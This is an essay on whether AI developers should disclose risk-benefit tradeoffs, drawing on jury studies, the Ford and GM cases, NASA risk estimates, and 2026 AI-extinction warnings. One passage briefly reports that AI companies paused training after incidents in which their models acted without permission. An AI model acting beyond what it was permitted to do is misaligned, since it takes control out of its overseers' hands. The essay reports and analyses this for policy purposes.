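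In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist MacCoun accepted the findings for the sake of argument but questioned Viscusi's explanation that they came from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. Every participant knew about the same deaths, and Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. They may instead have disagreed with him about what makes a company blameworthy.

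The scenarios also differed in what the company knew. The company with no analysis believed the risk was insignificant, while the others had calculated that about ten people would die. The law often treats knowingly taking a risk as worse than failing to notice it, so some of the extra punishment may have been for knowing the risk rather than for doing the analysis. This offers little reassurance for AI policy, because companies required to publish risk estimates could no longer claim they didn't know the risk.

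Jurors may also have wanted companies to spend more on safety than a simple cost-benefit test requires. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) suggests that jurors might expect a company to take any precaution unless its cost is disproportionate to the risk. This resembles the British test of gross disproportion. Viscusi's carmaker refused to spend $4 million to save a life officially valued at $3 million, a ratio of only 1.3, so a British inspector might well have ordered the change.

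Real juries award punitive damages much less often than Viscusi's participants did. Feigenson cites a RAND study of four American counties between 1985 and 1994, in which juries awarded them in only 2% to 7% of civil verdicts. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often a company would lose in court. The comparisons between groups are more informative, because everyone read about the same decision. Feigenson also notes that ExxonMobil, which had an obvious interest in the subject, partly funded the research programme, though he judges the studies on their merits.

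### Would a required analysis fare better?

The company in Viscusi's experiment always chose to do its analysis, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an analysis that a regulator required. If every AI developer had to publish a calculation, doing one would no longer make a developer look unusually cold. A developer could also tell a jury that the law required the calculation.

But a developer would still have to choose or defend the figures. Ford wrote its memo for a regulator and used a value of life close to the regulator's own, but its reputation still suffered. Using NHTSA's value did not sway Viscusi's participants either.

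Public agencies have also faced a backlash for stating tradeoffs openly. In 2003, critics noticed that the Environmental Protection Agency had published calculations in which preventing the death of someone over 70 counted for 37% less than preventing the death of a younger person. Older people's groups protested against this "senior death discount", as they called it, and the agency's head promised to stop using it. The agency continued to publish cost-benefit analyses. A duty to analyze costs and benefits can therefore keep the analysis going after a scandal, although officials may learn to avoid whichever number caused it.

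### Taboo and tragic choices

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why some comparisons offend people. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a young boy's liver transplant. In one version, the alternative was to spend the $1 million on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo tradeoff because it sets something people regard as sacred, a child's life, against money. In another version, which he calls a tragic tradeoff, the hospital could save only one of two boys.

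Participants condemned the administrator who chose the money over Johnny's life. But they also thought less of one who saved Johnny after long thought than of one who saved him at once, because they thought a decent person wouldn't need to deliberate between a life and a sum of money. When the choice was between two boys, they wanted careful deliberation and had more respect for the administrator who took longer.

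An honest AI developer could be judged harshly for carefully weighing risk against revenue. It can make the choice look tragic instead of taboo by comparing lives lost in a catastrophe with lives saved by new medicines. If the medical forecast is sound, this is also a better comparison. But the developer has an incentive to exaggerate medical benefits and leave out profits, even if profits were the main reason for its decision. In later work, Tetlock found that people object less when officials explain the same tradeoff in vague moral language, so the developer also has an incentive to be vague.

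### Is it sometimes better to hide the choice?

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, argues that societies sometimes obscure such decisions to protect the belief that life is priceless. A society has to decide how much of a scarce good to provide, such as dialysis machines or organs for transplant, and then who will get it. Either decision can contradict that belief. Societies therefore use lotteries, markets, or bodies such as juries that don't have to give reasons, and they change methods when the conflict becomes too obvious. Continuing to believe that lives are equal and priceless may make people treat each other better in other situations. Calabresi and Bobbitt also valued honesty, and they thought concealment had drawbacks.

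Dialysis shows both the appeal and the weakness of the argument for keeping such tradeoffs private. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get one of the few machines, considering factors such as income, family and churchgoing. A magazine article exposed these criteria in 1962, and people were appalled. Ten years later, Congress agreed to pay for treatment for almost everyone with kidney failure. The patients the committee would have rejected did not benefit from its privacy. Other campaigning and better technology also influenced Congress, but openness at least let people object to the shortage itself.

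The same reply applies to companies, where secrecy usually protects decision-makers more than the people at risk. By 2014, GM had told officials to avoid the word "defect". Managers at safety meetings had a habit, known as the "GM nod", of agreeing that something should be done when none of them intended to do it. Meanwhile, faulty ignition switches were killing drivers, and GM kept the problem from NHTSA for at least seven years.

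GM at first counted 13 deaths. Valued at $9.1 million per death, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, while the recall would have cost about $100 million, so an honest calculation would have favoured the recall. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the value of preventing the deaths to $455 million.

Viscusi found no sign that GM had analyzed the tradeoff between cost and safety. He suspects the earlier verdicts had taught the company to keep quiet, but acknowledges that nobody has established the connection. A company may also hide a defect simply to save money. Whatever the reason, GM's silence didn't preserve anyone's belief that life is priceless, because drivers didn't know there was a choice to make.

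### A risk estimate goes public

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post attracted more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The reaction grew when his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and gave the estimate of extinction risk quoted earlier. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

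Many people treated Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, as either a terrible blunder or an advertisement for the power of the company's products. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hubinger had estimated the risk without saying how much risk was acceptable, but readers could easily infer that a company that kept building must find the risk acceptable.

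Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, had a more technical complaint. A risk depends on the hazard, who or what is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, and he thought the warnings left all three unclear. Without those details, a risk number is alarming but hard to correct. If the danger is an engineered virus, for example, virus experts should help estimate it, and governments might reduce it by spending more on public health.

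Investors didn't penalise AI companies that week for being open about the risks. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that an analyst at S&P answered "No" when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse. Some investors thought the warnings might help AI companies, since governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Others worried that the warnings would encourage the White House to take a stake in Anthropic.

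The carmakers fared worse partly because their calculations became public after fires had burned particular people, while the deaths in Hubinger's estimate are still hypothetical. If an AI system caused a disaster, lawyers and journalists would search for every earlier estimate, and the response to them might be much closer to the one Ford faced.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, Anthropic delayed its next model's main training in November, and Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI by December. None of this shows that the posts changed anything. Nolan reports that both companies had already moved to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission, and that more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow development.

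The episode didn't make the companies state the tradeoff in numbers either. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) looked at how extinction might appear among the risks in the companies' share-sale documents. When Anthropic's prospectus became public in October, it described existential risk in words rather than numbers.

### How companies would adapt to a duty to publish

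The easiest way for a company to meet a duty to publish its risks is to describe them in words rather than numbers, as Anthropic does in its risk ratings. A company that fears lawsuits has even more reason to do this. Requiring a number would prevent it but would tempt companies to make the number small.

Such pressure can greatly distort estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles over the program's 135 flights.

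A company can get a low risk estimate without anyone lying. Suppose it is allowed to deploy a model if the chance of disaster is no more than 1 in 10,000, and its honest estimate, the product of three uncertain probabilities, is 1 in 2,000. If the staff halve each probability, the estimate falls to 1 in 16,000 and the model passes. Each choice might look reasonable to an outside reviewer because there is so little evidence for any of the three probabilities.

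A duty to publish benefits would tempt developers to exaggerate them. A developer could claim partial credit for curing every disease that AI might one day cure. Disproving the claim would take years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

Some organisations prefer to have no estimate. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that NASA had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. NASA's leaders feared that the number would do irreparable harm and stopped the work. They were right to distrust it, since six of the seven attempted landings succeeded and every crew returned. But NASA abandoned the method instead of improving it, so it had less evidence to counter its managers' optimism about the shuttle. An AI developer could comply with a law by publishing a routine document while the people making the real decision avoided writing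 anything down.

### Which remedies would help?

If a regulator set the risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues prefer, companies would no longer have to announce how many deaths they were willing to accept. Government approval can also help a company in court. A Texas appeals court overturned punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part because NHTSA had found similar parts acceptable. But officials also dislike blame, so they might choose vague limits. A strict limit would also give companies more reason to underestimate risk, so the regulator would need enough staff and access to produce its own estimates.

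Viscusi proposes instead to protect the analysis in court. A carmaker that followed the government's cost-benefit methods and used its official value of life could show the analysis to a jury in its defence, but plaintiffs couldn't introduce it separately. A company that ignored a safety measure its analysis favoured would lose this protection. This is a good rule for fuel tanks because it rewards companies for using a realistic value of life and acting on the result.

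It would be much harder to apply to AI. There is no official way to calculate the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe, so a company could follow approved rules for valuing lives and still choose a probability that made the release look safe. Judges would then have to decide whether the probability was honest. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that judges were less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk, but public anger can still affect them. In a related experiment that Feigenson describes, an airline declined a repair that would have cost slightly more than the expected damage. About 30% of judges wanted to punish the airline, compared with 84% of jurors, but 69% of judges did when the accident killed 290 people.

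A narrower protection would make more sense for AI. The law could stop plaintiffs from treating a risk estimate alone as proof of recklessness, but still let them show that the company falsified the estimate, withheld contrary evidence or ignored its own conclusions. California's SB 53 already contains a limited good-faith exception.

Viscusi's second experiment provides some support for a duty to publish both risks and benefits. When the company explained that similar analyses had led it to strengthen doors and add stability controls, the median award fell back to $1 million, the same as for a company with no analysis. An AI developer could likewise publish the safeguards it adopted and the releases it delayed alongside the risks it accepted. If all developers had to use the same format, none would suffer for being the first to state the tradeoff openly. The law would also have to punish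 false claims about benefits, which SB 53 does not.

Lawmakers may still have to choose between candid estimates and immediate publication. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and aviation officials generally waive penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. Pilots have filed well over a million reports. AI developers might similarly give a regulator more honest estimates than they would give the public, but if those estimates stayed confidential, voters would not see the tradeoff. As a compromise, developers could file the full analysis before a release, publish ranges for the main risks and benefits at the same time, and publish the rest after a fixed period. The filed version would stop a company from rewriting its reasoning after a disaster, and the delay would give its staff less reason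 to word the analysis with a future jury in mind.
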